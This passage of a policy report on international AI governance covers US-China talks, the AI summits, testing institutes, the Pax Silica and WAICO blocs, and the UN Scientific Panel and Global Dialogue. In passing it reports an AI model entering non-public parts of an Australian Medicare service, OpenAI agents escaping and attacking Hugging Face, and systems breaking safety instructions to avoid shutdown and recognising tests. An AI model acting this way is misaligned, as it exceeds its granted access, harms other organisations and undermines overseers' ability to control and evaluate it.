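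Distillation resembles free-riding, but the companies copy capability rather than safety. The two governments have never agreed to restrict the practice, so it breaks no promise between them. It becomes a safety problem if the copy keeps a dangerous skill but loses the original model's safeguards. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 with weak safeguards against hacking shows why this worries American officials, though it doesn't prove that Moonshot got the model's hacking skills by distillation.

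The accusation also makes cooperation on testing harder. An American company that suspects Chinese developers of copying its model's answers will hesitate to give Chinese evaluators extensive access to its best model. Chinese officials may suspect that American concern about safety is really about keeping a commercial lead. Bessent gave them some reason to think so when he said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments could keep the dispute out of the safety talks by starting with tests that each country runs on its own models, and comparing methods rather than answers.

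### Countries outside the room

A channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't cover most of the places where an accident could happen. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The September agreement would not have required the United States to warn Australia. As an American ally, Australia has other ways to find out, but a country with weaker ties to Washington might have to wait for the company or outside researchers to tell it.

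Other countries still benefit from the talks. If a warning prevents a war between the United States and China, everyone is safer, and no other country had to contribute. A better sandbox would protect hospitals in Kenya as well as in California. But the two governments will choose a threshold for alerts that suits them. The September proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, so an AI agent that shut down a port in a third country might not qualify.

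The chip dispute also affects other countries. The November controls apply to data centers outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. On November 24, Caixin reported that the United States had put several Southeast Asian companies on an export blacklist, one of them linked to Alibaba. The United States has reason to close this route, since renting chips abroad would otherwise let Chinese companies avoid its controls. But the host countries could lose business over a dispute they have no part in settling.

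China says it wants to include these countries. In November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described AI as a shared resource for humanity and opposed political divisions in governing it, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). That position may be sincere, but it also appeals to governments that resent American export controls and doesn't require China to limit its own models. The White House has said openly that it doesn't want global governance at all. The American and Chinese texts of September differ, but both set up a channel for only two countries, and neither gives the other 191 UN members a way to send or receive warnings.

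## The AI summits, the scientists' meetings and the rival blocs

Some international groups choose who takes part, which places them between a channel for two countries and a forum for all 193 members of the UN. Since 2023, governments have held four AI summits and linked their testing institutes in a network. Scientists from rival countries have met to agree on research priorities and warnings, and the United States and China have each assembled a bloc. The record of these efforts is some of the best evidence on whether a few well-chosen countries can do more for AI safety than a universal body.

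### Four summits

Britain invited only about 150 people to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but included China despite objections from some British politicians. The 28 countries present and the European Union signed a declaration that praised AI's opportunities and warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a pairing that Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds in many international texts on AI. The next day, a smaller group without China agreed that governments should help test new models before companies released them.

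At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to set thresholds for when a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no such thresholds. France had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to AI, and about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

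The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) later described that speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". A tougher text might have won over Britain, but it would have pushed the United States further away.

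New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Kratsios's speech there. The United States still endorsed the final declaration, as did China. Endorsing it committed the United States to little, because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

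| Summit | Governments behind the main statement | Who held back | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of those present | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Risk thresholds and company promises |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Inclusion, jobs, energy and access |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Neither the United States nor China | Development and wider use of AI |

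The summits became less substantive on safety as more countries joined, but the larger membership probably wasn't the main cause. The American position changed with the new government, which took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The 27 countries that had promised thresholds in Seoul also did not finish agreeing on them in the nine months before the larger meeting in Paris.

### What became of the Seoul promises

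Companies made more specific promises in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish safety policies by the Paris summit, stating the level at which they would treat risks as intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese company, and two developers from the United Arab Emirates.

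Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such policies before Seoul. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with them. The voluntary promise and its deadline therefore seem to have had some effect, although eight of the 20 signatories had published no policy that METR counted. Elon Musk's xAI had published a draft, but it missed its own deadline for the final version and didn't finish it until August.

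It is easier to check whether a company has published a policy than whether it follows one. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments. The Seoul text did not appoint anyone to settle such disputes.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised in Seoul not to build a model whose risks they couldn't contain. The promise made no exception for when a rival is careless, but all three companies later wrote such exceptions into their own policies, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The commitments were voluntary, so governments couldn't penalize the companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models have since come close to the frontier, never signed the commitments.

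### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024, ten members launched a network in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, though AISI's work on hacking shows that renaming an institute doesn't necessarily reduce its testing.

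The members have run several joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how much small differences in method changed the results. A larger group then tested two open models in ten languages. They found that safeguards varied by language and that automatic graders made enough mistakes to need human checking. A third exercise, in 2025, tested whether agents would leak private data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

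Agreements depend on this work, because two governments that test the same model and get different results have no common basis for setting a limit. The first two exercises used models with published weights, so no company had to disclose secrets. Inspectors checking a frontier developer's compliance would need much deeper access.

China is not a member of the network. It created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its release, they could warn each other about its weak safeguards, but the network had no Chinese member that might have raised the problem with Moonshot.

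### What the scientists produce

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. About 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers for the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

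The International AI Safety Report is officially written for the AI summits. An interim version informed the Seoul summit, and the full editions came out just before those in Paris and New Delhi. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. American researchers still took part, so the science probably suffered little. But governments commissioned the report to have one account of the evidence that they all accepted, and the country with the most frontier developers no longer formally endorses it. The new UN Scientific Panel has a similar task and will face the same difficulty in getting every government's agreement.

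The Singapore Consensus covers what researchers should work on next. Singapore's government organized meetings in April 2025 and May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in July. That edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for safeguards that are hard to strip out of open models. They have also made society's ability to cope with failures a separate priority, because misuse and accidents have exposed gaps in prevention. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as granting an agent as little access as possible and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

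Bengio and colleagues argue that agreeing on research and sharing much of it often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". If so, this kind of cooperation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, which would help to explain why American and Chinese companies could sign the same document. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Getting every developer to adopt known precautions is therefore the harder task, and a research agenda can't do it. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, helped to run the project, so the Consensus has had a direct link to one government from the start, but no international process has to act on it.

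The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more outspoken. In Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists listed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to make weapons of mass destruction. In a statement from Venice that September, participants called AI safety a global public good and asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies, require developers of the most capable models to demonstrate their safety, and pay for independent research on verification.

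The dialogues have no formal route into government, so they influence policy mainly through the people involved. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened them, and all four sit on the Singapore steering committee. So does Xue Lan, who has chaired an advisory committee on AI governance for the Chinese government. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. An idea can therefore move quickly from a private meeting in Venice to a document that officials read. But because some of the same people lead all three projects, agreement among them is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it looks.

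### Pax Silica

The newest groups are more concerned with industry. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centers that AI depends on. Seven countries founded it in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories to the declaration by August.

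On November 15, the seven founders signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect ports, power supplies, communications, and technologies that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow. The declaration condemns economic coercion and unauthorized transfers of technology, but it doesn't name China or specify how members will carry it out. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times (2026), in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent.

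Pax Silica could be very useful to a safety agreement. Its members include Japan, South Korea and the EU, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan. Inspectors would need the cooperation of these places to follow every new AI chip from the factory. The State Department has also invited bids, worth up to $50 million each, for a system that would verify cargo records cryptographically and identify risky shipments, starting in Panama. The system is meant to speed up trusted trade, but similar technology might help trace smuggled chips.

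The members have not used this leverage for safety. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI that promises a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and support for private investment. The text, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, does not contain the word "safety". This weakens the claim that small groups of friendly countries get more done. They may well do so, but only on the goals they share, and the leading member of this group currently wants faster growth and fewer rules.

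A government's membership doesn't give its citizens much of a say either. The Philippines has agreed to build a Pax Silica industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Maxwell, citing the *New York Times*, reports fears that the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

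China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal was not a reply to the American group. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), the signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Venezuela.

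The agreement makes WAICO an independent organization headquartered in Shanghai. It commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. WAICO is not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

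WAICO appeals to poorer countries mainly because it offers access to technology and training. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's ministry presented membership as a way to strengthen its digital partnerships. At the same conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. If the 28 founders other than China split these places equally, each would get about 36 a year. That is a modest number, but a government that has never been invited to join the institute network may still value them.

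| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Size | 25 signatories by August 2026 | 29 founding members |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains for AI | AI development and shared governance |
| Position on safety | Protects technology from hostile actors | Lists safe AI among its aims |
| Status in late 2026 | Ten members have signed a further declaration, with funding unclear | Has a founding agreement and a headquarters city |

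Neither group has told any company to hold back a dangerous model. Yet each describes the other as a threat to fair cooperation, or at least acts as if it were. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" and says a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. WAICO's founders also make up less than a sixth of UN members.

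A country can belong to both blocs. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Its president praised China's leadership in Shanghai three weeks after that list came out. Smaller countries have good reason to accept chips from one side and training from the other, and those that belong to both could pass warnings between them. But they are also convenient routes for hardware that one bloc has tried to keep from the other.

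### Whom the clubs leave out

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make the best case for selective groups. They argue that AI changes too quickly for one central body to govern, and that the United States and its allies can cooperate more deeply with each other than the UN's members can. They propose that coalitions start with the countries that matter most for a given problem and then add others. On military AI, for example, no broad agreement is possible until the United States and China agree. Some of these groups will duplicate each other's work, but Kerry and colleagues see this as an advantage. Governments could turn to another forum when one stalls, just as internet data can take another route when a connection fails.

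That argument works well for best-effort goods, because a better test is useful whichever institute invents it, and if Canada's project fails, Japan's may succeed. It works much less well for a weakest-link good, because one careless country can undo the precautions of ten careful ones.

A club can still reduce the danger without including everyone. In the earlier example, ten imaginary developers each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a global disaster. If a club persuaded eight of them to halve their risk while the other two carried on as before, the combined chance would fall from just under 10 percent to just under 6 percent. But the gain would disappear if each outsider's risk rose to 3 percent. That could happen if the outsiders sped up to overtake the club, or if risky projects moved to countries where the club's rules did not apply.

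In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that most countries, 118 in all, had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, which included the OECD and G20 principles and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Most of the 118 were in the developing world. Only the G7 members had taken part in all seven. The count of 118 is somewhat unfair as a measure of exclusion, since most countries have no way of joining the G7 or G20, and it would be lower today because so many governments signed in Paris and New Delhi.

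The figure is better evidence of which countries have a say than of which could defect. The United States, China and every other country with a leading developer were each party to at least one of the seven initiatives, so adding all 118 countries to the Bletchley group would not have brought in any more frontier laboratories.

But a developer can train models abroad. Malaysia signed none of the seven initiatives. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown there with suitcases full of hard drives and used rented Nvidia chips to train their models. Asia Times (2026) describes training in Southeast Asian data centers as a common response to American controls. No safety agreement applied to the engineers. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, though, a company could use the same route to evade the limit, and inspectors would need the consent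 of host governments that had no part in writing the rules.

Countries with cheap electricity and no frontier developer would be in a strong position to bargain. When such a country turns away a suspicious training run, it loses a paying customer, while most of the safety benefit goes to people elsewhere. The institute network has one African member, Kenya, and no equivalent of the ozone treaty's fund to pay such countries for complying. Pax Silica and WAICO offer investment and training, but neither requires countries to keep dangerous models under control in return.

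## The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

Malaysia signed none of the seven AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted in 2024, but it has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as the United States. The Assembly has since created two bodies for AI, neither of which can give orders to developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every government discuss it.

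### From an advisory report to two new bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for sharing data and a small AI office at the UN. The body did not propose an agency with inspectors and penalties, though it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

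Governments took up the first two ideas the same month, September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it, they committed to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026). Negotiating the details took another eleven months. The General Assembly created both bodies on August 26, 2025, when it adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

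| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Summarize existing research every year | Compare practices and look for common approaches |
| Main limit | May not prescribe policy | Covers civilian AI only and cannot impose duties |
| How long it lasts | Members serve until February 2029 | One more session, in May 2027 |
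| Who runs the office | The UN's digital office | Two UN agencies, ITU and UNESCO |

According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Panel presents its report to the Dialogue, and its co-chairs discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* notes that the Panel is not a regulator and will not enforce standards.

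Both bodies have modest means. The Panel has thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for money and other help. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) calls for a trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups can afford to attend the Dialogue. Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wrote the article with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora.

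### Forty experts and a disputed vote

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate.

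The General Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On February 12, 2026, the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Newsday reports that America's European allies voted in favor, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had managed a leading state-owned bank.

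In the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative calls the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Yet the United States had let the resolution creating both bodies pass by consensus six months earlier, and two American scientists sit on the Panel.

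### Independence compared with the climate panel

The closest model for the Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries when governments negotiated the Panel's terms, compares the two in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel, but richer countries strongly opposed anything that could let governments influence its findings.

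| | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | The Panel's members | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Who sets the procedures | The Panel's own leaders | A meeting of all member governments |
| Time for one assessment | A year | Six to seven years |
| Conflicts of interest | No published declarations | A committee reviews confidential declarations |

The Panel is therefore more independent of governments than the IPCC, and much faster. It wrote its first report in about three months. But governments can ignore the report more easily, because none of them approved any of its text. A government that has approved an IPCC finding can't easily dismiss it in the next negotiation, because it would be contradicting itself.

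The Panel's independence from donors and companies is harder to judge. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the Panel names its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they attached. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues don't claim that anyone has captured the Panel, but they want members to publish their financial interests and step aside when those conflict with the Panel's work. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

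They also want a firmer separation between the scientists and the UN's digital office, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat but has its own policies to promote. Oweke recalls that governments had not wanted to give that office the job, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donations.

The Panel could answer much of this criticism without a new resolution if its members published their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements. Britain's representative urged them to do so on the day of the vote, and Tucker and colleagues were still asking for such rules in July.

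### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on July 1. On catastrophic risk, the panel warned that AI's abilities were improving faster than the methods for managing its dangers. Novices might use AI to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognizing tests, so a good result may not show how a model will behave in use.

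Several findings bear directly on who could defect and who would notice:

- American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies were behind 91 percent of the total.
- The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent.
- Developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard evaluation and no outside check.
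- Government experts see mainly the test results that developers choose to share.

The Panel also found that the danger is greatest where people have the least say. Poorer countries are less able to limit the damage from misuse. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may fail for a user in rural Ethiopia.

The Panel comes close to endorsing the commons argument in its section on security. It suggests that quick, coordinated action on shared standards could avoid "the race to the bottom arising from pure competition between corporations and countries", but doesn't say what those standards should be. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicize the evidence.

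The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The ozone negotiators dealt with a similar problem by agreeing to a moderate cut and deepening it later. The Panel isn't allowed to recommend policies, so the Dialogue's members would have to propose a first step of that kind.

Tucker and colleagues think the report gives catastrophic risk too much space compared with the harm existing systems already do, and suspect this reflects the interests of some prominent members. The emphasis is easier to defend now, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the month the report appeared. But readers still can't tell how the members chose their priorities or where they disagreed.

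Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the Panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of themselves but uses a good deal of evidence from developers. For example, its account of Claude Mythos Preview repeats what Anthropic announced about the flaws the model found. It doesn't mention that Epoch AI had raised doubts in June about how much better the model was than older ones at finding flaws.

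### Two days in Geneva

"My message to governments is simple: do not wait," Guterres said when the report came out (UN News, 2026). Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. Guterres told them that 193 nations were taking part, but the UN counted 163 delegations, and the EU's diplomatic service reported more than 170 countries in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Even the lowest count is about twice the number of governments that backed the declaration at the New Delhi summit. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organizations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

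The agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. Ministers also held a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the many AI forums relate to one another. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about economic growth and wider use of AI. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and, like the Panel, warned of a race to the bottom.

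On the eve of the meeting, Kawamori (2026) wrote in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that the meeting's central question was whether AI could benefit everyone without catastrophic harm. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to verify risks.

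He asked companies to test any system that children can reach, block sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with a person. He also wanted companies to disclose how much carbon their systems emit and how much water and land they use. His "red lines" covered human rights and the need for people to make high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. He did not propose a limit on dangerous abilities or a way to check on frontier developers.

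National statements had a similar gap. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), from the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reports that governments often called for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw governments' views converging:

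1. AI is promising for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
2. Poorer countries need investment in computing power, data and skills.
3. Everyone involved must respect human rights and protect children at every stage of a system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

This list omits loss of control, catastrophic misuse and any duties for frontier developers. The Dialogue's remit excluded military AI from the start, although Guterres acknowledged that the same models and chips had already reached the battlefield.

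The leaders of the safety theme, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, wanted more than this. Two weeks after the summary appeared, they called for every new system to be independently tested against agreed thresholds before release. They also wanted developers to publish their safety procedures, and incidents to be monitored and reported. These measures resemble parts of Amodei's plan and of the bills in Congress, so the Dialogue had ideas for restraining developers, but governments did not agree on them.

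### Capacity, safety and being heard

Before the Geneva meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

This preference is one of the more important results of the process. The submissions suggest that most UN members are more worried about missing out on AI than about an accident with frontier AI, although Hausenloy and Dennis had argued that these governments would be free to press for caution. The two concerns overlap, because a country needs trained staff and computers to test a model before its hospitals use it. But a country can also spend the money for staff and computers on adopting AI faster.

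Developing countries have pressed this point at every stage. In February, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for rules that guarantee developing countries "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. The South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, calls for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI is the one common theme on which the UN could deliver commitments.

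Guterres proposes to meet some of these demands with a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries have also nominated centers for a training network. His speech did not link the fund to safety. Like the ozone treaty's fund, the AI fund could pay countries to follow agreed rules, such as checking who rents their chips. Without a condition like this, it could let more places run a dangerous model without making any of them more careful.

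China supports both the Panel and a larger UN role, and its representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". This position suits many developing countries, and the Dialogue can't require Chinese developers to slow down. China's main effort to build an institution, WAICO, is outside the UN.

Civil society groups complain that the UN consults them but gives them little influence. They sent the largest share of the written submissions, and more than half of all the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) argues that senior government officials still decide most of the terms of the discussion, so these groups can contribute evidence but do little to shape the agenda. The paper also reports little discussion of domestic surveillance or of which companies and governments were responsible for particular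 harms.

CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarizes more practical requests from five coalitions. The coalitions asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice for speakers and a way for people who don't get the floor to contribute. They also asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, among them bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of these bans is among the four areas of convergence.

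Better procedures would help these groups be heard but would not give them power over a developer. Aneja and Gupta recognize this and want the Dialogue to give regulators and campaigners tools they can use in their own countries, such as purchasing standards and incident-reporting rules.

### The Security Council and the next Dialogue

By September, AI had become one of the main subjects at the UN. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

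On September 23, France's foreign minister chaired the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This partly answers the American objection from February, since peace and security was one of the core missions the United States wanted the UN to concentrate on.

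The United States was not persuaded, and Kratsios warned at this meeting against letting dialogue drift toward global governance. A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. China took the opposite position. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into his country's Medicare statistics on the day of the meeting, so the Council's members had a fresh example of one country's developer harming another country.

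The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. On October 16, the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair it. They have a harder task than their predecessors, who only had to summarize a discussion. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs should work toward common understandings on priorities for international governance. They have about six and a half months to prepare, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after May.

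Finlay and Bogantes Zamora think the scientists and diplomats are working separately. They want a formal channel to bring the Panel's evidence into the negotiations before May, and a common safety baseline drawn from existing standards. The channel would be more useful than the baseline if it let governments ask the Panel specific questions, such as which tests a regulator with ten employees should run first.

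The UN will also have a new secretary-general by then, because Guterres's second term ends on December 31, 2026. Much of this work has depended on him: he appointed the advisory body, recommended the Panel's members and proposed the fund. The Security Council recommends each new secretary-general to the General Assembly, and any of its five permanent members can veto a candidate. The United States or China can therefore block someone who seems likely to press too hard on AI. Guterres's successor could also let the work fade without opposing it, by raising less money for it.

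### 193 votes and two leading countries

The United States and China have two of the General Assembly's 193 votes and 90 percent of the computing power the Panel counted. Other members can outvote either country, as they did the United States in February, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, but either country can veto its decisions. So no part of the UN can restrain a frontier developer against its host government's wishes.

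Seeking consensus can also weaken an agreement. Suppose 150 governments would require independent tests before a model's release, 40 would accept only voluntary tests and three would accept neither. A text they could all sign would either omit tests or mention them too vaguely to change anything. A vote would produce the stronger text, but if the three include a country with a leading developer, the rule would not cover the strongest models. The ozone treaty's members can outvote one another on tighter limits only because each accepted that procedure when it joined, and the Dialogue has no such treaty behind it.

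The UN also has few people who could check a developer's claims. The Panel credits 21 people from across the UN system with supporting its report, in work ranging from drafting to fundraising. The Panel reviews existing research and has no laboratory. AISI, by contrast, spent five months building a single hacking test. The Panel has no right to see companies' private evidence, so it would probably learn about a dangerous result that a developer had hidden from news reports.

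The UN has been slow to act on AI, as its critics say, but the Panel works quickly now that it exists. The Panel's first report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact, and the leading developers released several generations of models in that time. But by the time the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel had published a brief on how OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July. The IPCC could not have assessed an event within two months. The delay comes from negotiations among governments, which a faster panel doesn't speed up.

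Universal membership could still affect developers, because each UN member decides what its hospitals and ministries may buy and who may rent computers on its territory. If 100 governments agreed to buy only models that had passed the same independent tests, a developer would have a commercial reason to have its models tested, whatever the US and Chinese governments thought of global governance. Those 100 governments would need to share testers, since the Panel found that most countries can't assess a frontier model. They would also have to refuse useful models that had not passed, which would be hard for governments that came to Geneva asking for more access to AI.

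## Linking the small forums to the United Nations

The UN can reach every government, but it can't test a frontier model. Some smaller groups can, and they have better access to companies, chips and secrets, but most countries don't belong to them. Several diplomats and researchers therefore want to link these groups to the UN. The benefit would depend on what the link covers, because governments share test results far more readily than they accept limits on their own companies.

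### Four kinds of link

A small forum and the UN could share evidence, such as test results or accident reports. The forum could also write a standard and let every country adopt it. Or governments could agree to give one of these bodies a political mandate to do a particular job.

| Kind of link | What exists now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
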